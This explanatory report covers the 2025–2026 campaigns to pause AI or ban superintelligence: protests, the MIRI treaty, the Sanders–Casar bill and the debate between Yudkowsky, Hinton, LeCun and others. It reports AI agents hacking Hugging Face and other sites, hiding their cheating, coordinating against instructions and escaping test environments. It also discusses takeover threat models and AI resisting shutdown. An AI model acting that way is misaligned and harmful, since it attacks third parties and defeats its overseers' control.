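| 28 February 2026, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | 300 at the peak (Transformer); more than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the day, including the assembly afterwards (Pull the Plug) |
| 21 March 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 (Trazzi); dozens (Republic World) |
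| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Over 200 (Hindustan Times, citing the San Francisco Chronicle); about 400 (Financial Express) |
| 14 November 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 (Enikos) |
| 21 November 2026, London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds (Yeni Şafak) |

The London protests grew roughly tenfold between the summer of 2025 and February 2026. Growth after that is hard to see, because "hundreds" in November could mean more people than in February or fewer. The November rally in San Francisco was smaller than the July march by any count, possibly because the organisers had spread that day's protests over about 20 cities. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, reported that PauseAI's French chapter planned a march in Paris for the same date, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty.

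These crowds are tiny compared with those of other movements. Police estimated that about 750,000 people marched through London in February 2003 against the invasion of Iraq. Supporters of a pause usually prefer other comparisons. *Is pausing AI possible* points to European opposition to genetically modified (GM) food and German opposition to nuclear power, where the public overcame a large industry. The essay stresses the importance of trigger events in both cases. Within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's government decided to close its reactors, but by then Germans had been protesting against nuclear power for decades. PauseAI is three years old and expects to have far less time than they had.

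*Go mobilize* also draws lessons from the GM protests, but concludes that a pause would be hard to win in the short run because the AI protesters had no political allies. That was a fair description in 2023, but legislators in Britain and the United States have since introduced bills to ban superintelligence, so the protesters now have a few allies.

The marchers' reasons vary. In London in February, the crowd included picture-book illustrators who accused AI companies of stealing their work, people worried about data centres' water use, and a graduate in computational intelligence who said he "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity". In San Francisco in July, people also complained of rising rents and lost jobs. The protesters quoted from the November march in London spoke mainly about extinction and superintelligence.

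PauseAI UK saw the February march as a success because the two camps came in equal numbers, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI's leaders say people who came because of present harms ended up supporting a pause of their own accord. That is the organisers' impression, and Pull the Plug still has different demands. Lurken told Transformer that there were good points on both sides and nobody had to choose between them. Avoiding that choice is easy enough at a march where everyone can shout "slow down", but it would be harder if a government offered to protect artists and regulate data centres while leaving frontier training alone.

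### Hunger strikes, blockades and the split in Stop AI

In September 2025 three men were on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Reichstadter, then 45, sat outside Anthropic in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he had consumed only water, vitamins and electrolytes since dinner on 31 August. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a few days later outside Google DeepMind in London, and Trazzi was the first of the three to end his strike. He says their main demand was that Hassabis support a conditional pause, which Hassabis seemed to do in January 2026 when answering a journalist. The strike may have helped put the question on the agenda, but nothing else links the two events.

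Stop AI's members have gone further by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Police arrested some of them, and the case went to trial. In November 2025, while Altman was on stage at a public event in San Francisco, someone from the public defender's office served him with a subpoena on behalf of the accused. Such blockades are illegal but peaceful, and they bring a small group a lot of publicity.

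That same month the group split. According to one of Stop AI's leaders, Kirchner punched him in a dispute over the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared a few days later. His former colleagues feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack took place. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. Stop AI's members reported a founder to the company they were campaigning against, which suggests they took non-violence seriously. The episode also shows that a small group has little control over a member who stops listening to it.

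Pull the Plug took up direct action in 2026. That autumn, four of its activists interrupted a technology dinner at a London hotel, where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. They were still shouting as people wrestled them out of the door, and they later posted a video on Instagram. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender who had never done anything like it, told a reporter that she had joined after a summer of alarming news about AI and wanted to show people they need not feel powerless.

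PauseAI wants to keep its distance from this style of protest. Its leaders march to show how many ordinary people care, and think disruptive tactics would frighten off the people they most need. In June 2026 they wrote that parts of the anti-AI scene had an inflammatory and occasionally violent tone. They promised to refuse alliances with anyone they expected to encourage violence, and to publicly denounce any group that did. They believe the movement could recover from most mistakes, but that being slow to break with a violent faction might destroy it. PauseAI's partnership with Pull the Plug is awkward because PauseAI does not let its own members interrupt a dinner, even though doing so is not violence.

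Research on other movements suggests that such groups may help one another even when they disagree. In experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, radical tactics by one faction of a movement increased support for a moderate faction, which looked more reasonable by comparison. PauseAI's leaders make a similar point using a scheme by the activist Bill Moyer, which they admit is a rule of thumb. Moyer thought successful movements need "rebels" as well as organisers, reformers inside institutions and sympathetic citizens. If the same effect holds in the AI movement, PauseAI benefits from blockades that it would never allow, but it cannot count on this because the public may not distinguish between groups with "AI" in their names.

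### Do legislators need a movement behind them?

PauseAI's main argument for protest is that politicians need public pressure to act, even after experts have briefed them on the dangers of AI. A politician may leave such a briefing more or less convinced but do nothing, because acting would mean fighting a growing industry and no voter has ever written to her about it. Fournes and da Rui say they have seen this happen. At their conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

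On this view, better arguments would not change much, because the politician already accepts them but lacks evidence that voters will remember how she acted. PauseAI therefore cares more about how many letters people send than about how well they write them. It borrows an idea from the sociologist Charles Tilly, that politicians respond to movements that look worthy, united, numerous and committed. It does not claim that a movement is enough by itself. A pause would also need agreement among experts and officials and a treaty text that governments could adopt, and PauseAI mostly leaves those to other organisations.

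Bricmont's remark is real evidence, but it comes from one politician, and asking for public support can be a polite way of declining. PauseAI's leaders themselves mention human cloning as a counterexample, since governments restricted it without any mass movement demanding it. They reply that AI has so much more money and national rivalry behind it that politicians need a stronger push this time. This is plausible, but the same money and rivalry would also make a movement less likely to succeed.

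Many people who work on AI safety prefer quieter methods. In a discussion among them in early 2025, several explained why they did not support PauseAI even though they wanted AI to slow down. Some thought that asking for a pause would get them excluded from talks when legislators were ready to pass milder rules, such as requiring companies to report their safety tests. One argued that the 2023 letter already looked like a false alarm, and that they should save their credibility for a time when a pause might be possible. Others distrusted the claims on PauseAI's website or thought a pause was unwise. One supporter admitted feeling silly for backing PauseAI, because public protest brings less status than research papers and policy reports, and guessed that others held back their support for the same reason.

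Defenders answered that demanding a pause makes milder proposals look moderate, and that no politician will consider a pause if nobody asks for one. One of them read the research on protest and found many observational studies, and about four natural experiments, linking non-violent protest to the votes or policies that protesters wanted. (A natural experiment uses a chance difference, such as rain on the day of a march, to separate the effect of a protest from the public mood that produced it.) He saw no sign that minor faults, such as a few exaggerated claims on a website, make protests backfire. The evidence is encouraging for PauseAI, but findings from much larger movements may not apply to a march of 300 people.

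The worry about being shut out of the discussion has also weakened. By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves discussing a slowdown, so raising the subject no longer makes anyone look like a crank. The protesters can't take much credit for this, since Amodei attributes his change of mind to other causes, including the Hugging Face incident. The bills to ban superintelligence also came after that incident, and the timing suggests that the agents' behaviour influenced legislators more than the marches had.

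PauseAI's leaders say that a crisis briefly makes previously impossible changes possible, but only for a movement that already exists and can absorb newcomers. One came in the summer of 2026. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, then reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

Two months later the march to Downing Street still drew only hundreds. People who fill in a form do not necessarily turn up, as the sociologist Doug McAdam found when he studied Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends among the participants and earlier experience of activism. PauseAI cites this study to explain why it spends so much effort on local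 groups, where newcomers can make friends with other activists. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher at the July march in San Francisco, doubted that demonstrations alone would change anything, but thought they might get people to take the easier step of contacting their representatives.

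## The campaign to ban superintelligence

Some campaigners want governments to outlaw superintelligence before anyone builds it. Their demand is narrower than that of PauseAI, a related campaign, which would stop companies from training the most powerful general models, including some much like those already on sale. Many of those who want to ban superintelligence are happy for companies to keep improving AI for medicine or science. The campaigners have collected signatures, briefed members of the British Parliament, drafted a treaty and, in September 2026, brought a bill to the US Congress. Their allies range from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

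### Why a superintelligence might kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the best-known version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which spent about two decades on how to build such a system safely before it began campaigning against building one. Their argument has six steps:

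1. Machines can become far more intelligent than people. By intelligence they mean the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes. They see no reason why the human brain should be the limit, and computers are faster than brains and can run many copies of the same mind.
2. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, but nobody writes the machinery that results and nobody can read it.
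3. A system trained to succeed at hard tasks behaves as if it wants things. Training rewards persistence, so the system learns to find ways around obstacles.
4. It will not want what its developers intended. Evolution favoured people who liked the taste of energy-rich food, and people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals that come out of training to be just as hard to guess in advance.
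5. A superintelligence with such goals would use up resources that people need to live, and would remove anyone able to stop it. A chess novice cannot predict the moves of a top chess program but can predict who will win.
6. People get one try. Developers can study and correct a weak system, but their methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to kill them.

The conclusion applies to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle build one safely after much more work.

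Most of these steps would support extra safety research just as well as a ban. Developers who build systems they do not understand, with goals they did not choose, have an engineering problem, and engineers normally solve such problems by learning from failures. According to the last step, they could not do so here, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. The demand for a ban therefore rests mainly on the claim that people get only one try.

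The case for a ban also depends on timing, since a ban would be unnecessary if researchers were likely to solve alignment before any company built a superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that researchers are not on track to do so. The four, who work at MIRI and drafted the treaty described below, point out that the field has not solved much easier problems. Users can still get models to produce what their developers forbid, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to train this out of them.

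The companies hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work for developers much more cautious than today's. But they warn that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

### Hinton, Bengio and the 10% argument

Hinton is less certain. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within about thirty years at 10% to 20%. He argues that an agent with almost any goal will find more control useful for achieving it. He also knows of hardly any cases where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The exception he gives is a baby controlling its mother, and in 2025 he suggested that developers try to give AI something like a mother's instincts.

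Yoshua Bengio attributes the danger to agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Other developers could use it as a check on their agents. Hinton and Bengio have ideas for making a superintelligence safe but no working methods yet, which is consistent with a ban that ends when someone shows that such a method works.

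Scher and colleagues believe even these weaker estimates justify a ban. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. They note that nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

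This argument requires much less confidence than the book's, but it still requires a meaningful probability. An engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate from the records of thousands of pumps, but there are no past superintelligences to count. The survey shows that many informed people are worried, which is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the true figure is 10% or 0.1%.

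### LeCun and "AI as Normal Technology"

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he believes the companies are taking the wrong approach. He thinks language models, trained mainly on text, lack a working picture of the physical world and plan poorly, and he has said that a house cat understands more. In his view, more chips and data would not fix this. He told TIME in 2024 that it is a fallacy to assume an intelligent system wants to take control. The design he proposed in 2022 includes a part that learning cannot change, which scores the outcomes a system predicts for its actions. Developers could write safety limits into that part and improve the machine over many years, as engineers did with the jet engine.

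If LeCun is right about language models, a narrow ban on superintelligence would have little effect on the companies, because they could not have built it anyway. His view is a bigger problem for people who want to enforce the ban by limiting chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a different kind of AI would probably need far less compute, and that their treaty would then fail to catch it.

His point about wanting control does not really answer Hinton, who assumes only that control is useful for reaching other goals. The fixed safety module would address the fear of unintended goals if it worked. But it is part of a different kind of system from the language models most leading companies are training, so it offers little reassurance about them.

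In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to change how they worked before they could benefit. They object to treating intelligence as a single scale on which machines will soon pass people. They argue that safety depends on how much power an AI system has, and that people can withhold power from a capable system. They expect companies to let AI handle important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones, where a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail first.

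Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that alignment is the only defence. They argue that operators can audit an AI system, limit its permissions, monitor it and cut it off, as they do with other software. They think restricting AI to a few approved groups could make the world more fragile by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. They would rather strengthen society's defences against whatever goes wrong.

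Scher and colleagues doubt that society can adapt in time. Some technologies favour the attacker so strongly that defenders cannot keep up, and they suggest biological weapons may be one. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have a few years' head start. The comparison with electricity is also weak because an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, even if hospitals take decades to reorganise around AI. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does not protect anyone if AI speeds up AI research.

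### What the incidents of 2026 change

Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* argues, more crudely than other sceptics, that current AI is a tool for tightly defined tasks and does not choose or act independently. That description has been hard to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that the same system accessed four other publicly available services, and that a Meta model broke into another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had hacked the website of the country's public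 health insurance plan in June, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

These incidents strengthen the middle of the argument, since developers got behaviour they had not intended and the agents kept working around obstacles. They also weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, because nobody at OpenAI decided that the agents had earned access to the open internet.

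LeCun's view of the technology also looks weaker, because systems built on language models carried out a long, coordinated operation that his account makes unlikely. He could still be right that the approach will stall before reaching superintelligence, since breaking into computers is the kind of work these models are trained on most.

The evidence for the steps in the argument that lead to a ban is much weaker. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how their test was scored, which is far from wanting to wipe out humanity. People noticed the attack, stopped it and investigated it, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor think safety normally improves. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this too, since they say developers can recover from every failure until the first one that is too big. The two theories predict almost the same events until a superintelligence exists, so the incidents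 cannot show whether people get only one try. Campaigners have a stronger case when they cite the incidents as proof that companies do not reliably control the models they have.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement's only demand is that governments prohibit the development of superintelligence at least until there is strong public buy-in and a broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

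More than 800 public figures had signed the statement when it was published, and the public added more than 100,000 signatures in the following months. The initial signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Prince Harry, the singer will.i.am and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The institute's statement asked for much more than the six-month letter of 2023 but was far shorter. It included no compute limit, inspector or penalty. Its two conditions replaced the fixed term, so signatories no longer have to guess how long safety research will take. Both conditions would be hard to judge. Scientists would have to agree that a system is safe before anyone had built one, perhaps using evidence from weaker systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not trust such evidence. Public buy-in might mean a referendum, a vote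 in a legislature or just a favourable poll, and the statement leaves open which countries' publics count.

The second condition gives people a say even if the engineers succeed, which matters a lot to some signatories. The preamble mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control, as well as national security risks and extinction. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck could therefore sign without sharing Hinton's view of how machines form goals.

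Bannon has spent years attacking technology billionaires and what he calls transhumanism, the hope of improving or replacing human beings through technology. In 2025 he campaigned against a proposal in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Beck has long warned his audience that AI could threaten freedom and human purpose. Hinton signed the same statement mainly because he fears that people will lose control of AI.

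### Conservative and religious support

Other conservatives share Bannon's reasons. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, argued at a conference of national conservatives in September 2025 that transhumanism threatens ordinary workers and a Christian idea of the person. Religious leaders tend to welcome AI as a tool but not as a replacement for people. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump to support the rapid development of AI that cures diseases, but to oppose autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Pope Leo XIV told his cardinals in 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI raised new questions about human dignity, justice and labour, as the industrial revolution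 had in the time of Leo XIII, but he did not ask for a ban in that speech.

The religious case does not depend on the extinction argument. Someone who thinks machines should never take over the work or judgement that belongs to people has a reason to oppose even a perfectly obedient superintelligence. Hinton's reason would disappear if researchers solved alignment, so part of the coalition might leave once the first condition was met. This makes little difference for now, because neither group thinks the companies are ready.

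The alliance met in public at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington in September 2026. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke there on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Sanders and Republicans including Bannon attended an AI conference that week, evidently the same one. Both men also oppose the spread of data centres.

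They still disagree about some AI policy. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, wants Trump and China's president Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable deal to end the AI race. When Sanders published his bill, Steinhauser told Roll Call that Sanders deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously. But Steinhauser did not endorse the ban and preferred "a more measured approach".

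### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI, a London nonprofit, set out to win over legislators one at a time. By May 2025 its staff had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, counting members of the devolved legislatures. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, found that few of the parliamentarians were up to date on AI. The group asked each to back a short statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and that Britain should introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 had backed it, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative former environment minister.

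More than 100 politicians took a public position without a mass movement behind them, which is some evidence against PauseAI's view that briefings alone do little. But they signed a request for binding regulation, a much weaker demand than a ban, and signing takes less courage than voting against the government.

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, proposed by a backbencher rather than the government, and such bills seldom become law unless the government gives them time in Parliament. Britain has less of the frontier AI industry than the United States, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would affect it more than other leading developers.

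### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues explains how the world would stop a company or a government that wanted to build a superintelligence anyway, which none of these British efforts does. It defines a superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but would stop development far below that level because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce something dangerous. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on an executive council with the power to change the rules. Other countries would join over time.

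The treaty limits each training run by the number of computing operations it uses:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Free of approval and monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

The treaty's limits are low enough that nobody could train another model like DeepSeek's R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

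Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At about half their top rated speed, 16 H100s would perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size would pass the lower limit in about a week but take about two years to reach the upper one. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a limit of only eight advanced chips.

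PauseAI would restrict the publication of more efficient training methods, while the treaty would restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the 10^24 limit would produce a model as capable as one that needs about 2.4 × 10^26 operations at the start. A single invention can have an even larger effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven. Without restrictions on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not think anyone should do.

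They would therefore forbid work on more capable general AI while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The four think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about it.

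If a country outside the coalition headed towards superintelligence, the members would begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions, and might then disrupt its work by other means. The draft has to be vague about those means, because few governments would sign a treaty that specified when they would attack each other's data centres.

The halt could last for decades. Leaders might end it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, scientists had agreed on methods for superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. They might also require solutions to mass unemployment and concentrated power.

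Scher and colleagues are unusually open about the drawbacks of a treaty. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments would gain tools that an authoritarian could abuse. They reply that without a treaty a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, which would leave between one and ten people in control of it. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who accepts *AI as Normal Technology* would see it as weighing the real drawbacks of inspections against a hypothetical danger.

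The draft may already be too lenient by its own reasoning. It focuses on training and leaves existing models in use, but it warns that governments would also have to control use once a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Companies have trained stronger models in the year since the draft was written in November 2025.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". He introduced the full text on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and impose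 a pause on a much larger group of models.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that the pause would cover any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked AI could therefore prolong the pause by delaying appointments, while one who disliked the bill could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and writing permissive rules.

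After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit its plans before development and get final approval before any public release, according to Roll Call. A board of scientists would advise the department, whose staff would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycles. The staff would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

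Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he promises an immediate halt to "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The bill targets this capacity through a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which also includes helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for.

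The difference matters because AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. If the law treated such help as a warning sign, the department could ask questions about it. Under an outright ban, the companies would have to decide when a model stops assisting researchers and starts replacing them, and people who decided wrongly would face prison.

Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, a sentence the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve and cancels its charter. The government would also have to pursue agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

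### Would the bill ban a model that exists today?

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, included any system that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance in most domains. Both versions also include any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

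| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Does a leading model of 2026 count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Quite possibly |
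| The bill, 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | It depends which humans and which tasks |

An inspector applying the bill to Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, would first need to know which humans to compare it with. Astra can translate between dozens of languages, write working software and answer university examination questions in almost any subject. Hardly any single person can do all of that, so Astra probably beats an average adult on most written tasks, though it beats the best specialist in each field far less often. The result would also depend on how the inspector divided up human abilities. Astra would have the advantage if the list consisted of examination subjects, but people would if it consisted of whole jobs, such as running a school or raising a child.

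The 3 September wording would have been much harsher, because Astra only had to equal people across a "broad range" of tasks to meet the definition. Read literally, it might have required the government to destroy a product that millions of people were using. The sponsors seem to have noticed the problem, since both of their changes narrow the definition.

Astra is more likely to pass the second test. Nobody has shown that it could disempower humanity, although an inspector could not safely test this directly.

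The bill's list of precursors includes deceiving humans. A prosecutor could make a decent case that OpenAI's models already do this, because the company's agents hid their cheating in July. If the bill bans every system with that characteristic, it may ban ordinary products, which would be hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that it does not pause all AI.

The compute test is much clearer. OpenAI has not published the figure for Astra, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, so Astra is almost certainly above the threshold. A new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 would fall below it. MIRI's treaty would prohibit such a model, but companies could train it during the pause unless it met the definition of superintelligence or showed a precursor.

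### Who backs the bill, and what else Congress could pass

Several employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Some insiders would therefore accept prison terms for work in their own industry, though these endorsements don't indicate how many of their colleagues agree.

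Casar acknowledged that people inside and outside the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues, who strongly support a ban, gave this objection some support in 2025 when they estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after about six months if only America paused. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would require American diplomats to seek an international agreement on AI, but the domestic pause would start before they had one.

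The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump said at the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence. Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if the party won both chambers in the November elections.

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced an alternative to a ban, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to let the Department of Energy test them, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without taking part. The department would then have to propose permanent rules to Congress. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Sanders and Casar's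 threshold, and development could continue during the tests. Hawley and Blumenthal want to collect evidence before choosing a remedy, whereas Sanders and Casar think the existing evidence already justifies stopping.

The AI Kill Switch Act is named after a different remedy, a switch that operators can use to shut down a system they have already built. A kill switch makes sense if systems remain weak enough for people to shut them down. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superintelligence would anticipate the switch and prevent anyone from using it.

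ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions milder steps. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share frontier models with the government before release. In early September ten House members from both parties urged House leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. Like Sanders, they cited the agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

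## Freeze AI Now and the moratoria on data centres

Many Americans who want to slow AI down worry less about superintelligence than about their jobs, their electricity bills and their children's schools. On 20 October 2026 some of them walked out of classes and workplaces to demand that the country "Freeze AI Now". Others have been trying to stop companies from building data centres near their homes, and a bill before Congress since March 2026 would stop construction nationwide.

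### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable, the nonprofit that organised the walkout, was less than two months old at the time. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labour unions founded it to press for federal AI laws, KQED reports. Four days before the walkout, Irreplaceable listed 22 partners, including National Nurses United, Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and the youth climate group Sunrise Movement. Stop the AI Race was also on the list, but most of the partners normally campaign on issues other than AI.

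KQED counted rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. Four days earlier the website had named only 22 sites, 19 of them universities, so either many groups signed up late or the list was incomplete. Nobody seems to have published a national turnout figure. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where Stop the AI Race had gathered at least 200 in July. The walkout is better evidence of the campaign's geographic spread than of its size.

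Some critics doubt that the campaign is a popular movement. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week and has not named its donors. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that released the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Protos sees the campaign as a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

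The complaint about donor secrecy is fair, especially against a group that objects to a few rich people deciding everyone's future. Paying organisers is less suspicious, since unions and political parties do it too. Some of the partners also had their own objections to AI long before Irreplaceable existed. National Nurses United, for example, has been fighting hospital software since the early 2000s.

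### What the demand would freeze

The organisers wanted an immediate freeze on AI development until the public had a voice in how companies develop and use AI, a share in its economic benefits, and protection from catastrophic risks. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* and the Florida station WTXL both give these three conditions but are less clear about what the freeze would cover. FOX 5 DC mentions data-centre development in one sentence and AI development in the next, while WTXL refers to "new AI development". Neither report mentions a compute threshold or who would decide when the conditions had been met.

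Taken literally, a freeze on AI development would stop a university from training a small model to read X-rays. Irreplaceable probably does not want that, because it says on its website that it looks forward to AI that speeds up science. It sums up its aims there as "a say, a stake, and a slowdown", and defines the slowdown as preventing AI systems that pose existential risks to humans and the planet. That demand is much narrower than the slogan "Freeze AI Now" and fairly close to a ban on superintelligence.

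The stake is the hardest of the three to define. It could mean a tax on AI companies, publicly owned shares, stronger unions or something else, and people who agree that they deserve a stake may disagree about each of these. A freeze that depended on settling the question could last long after engineers had made the models safe.

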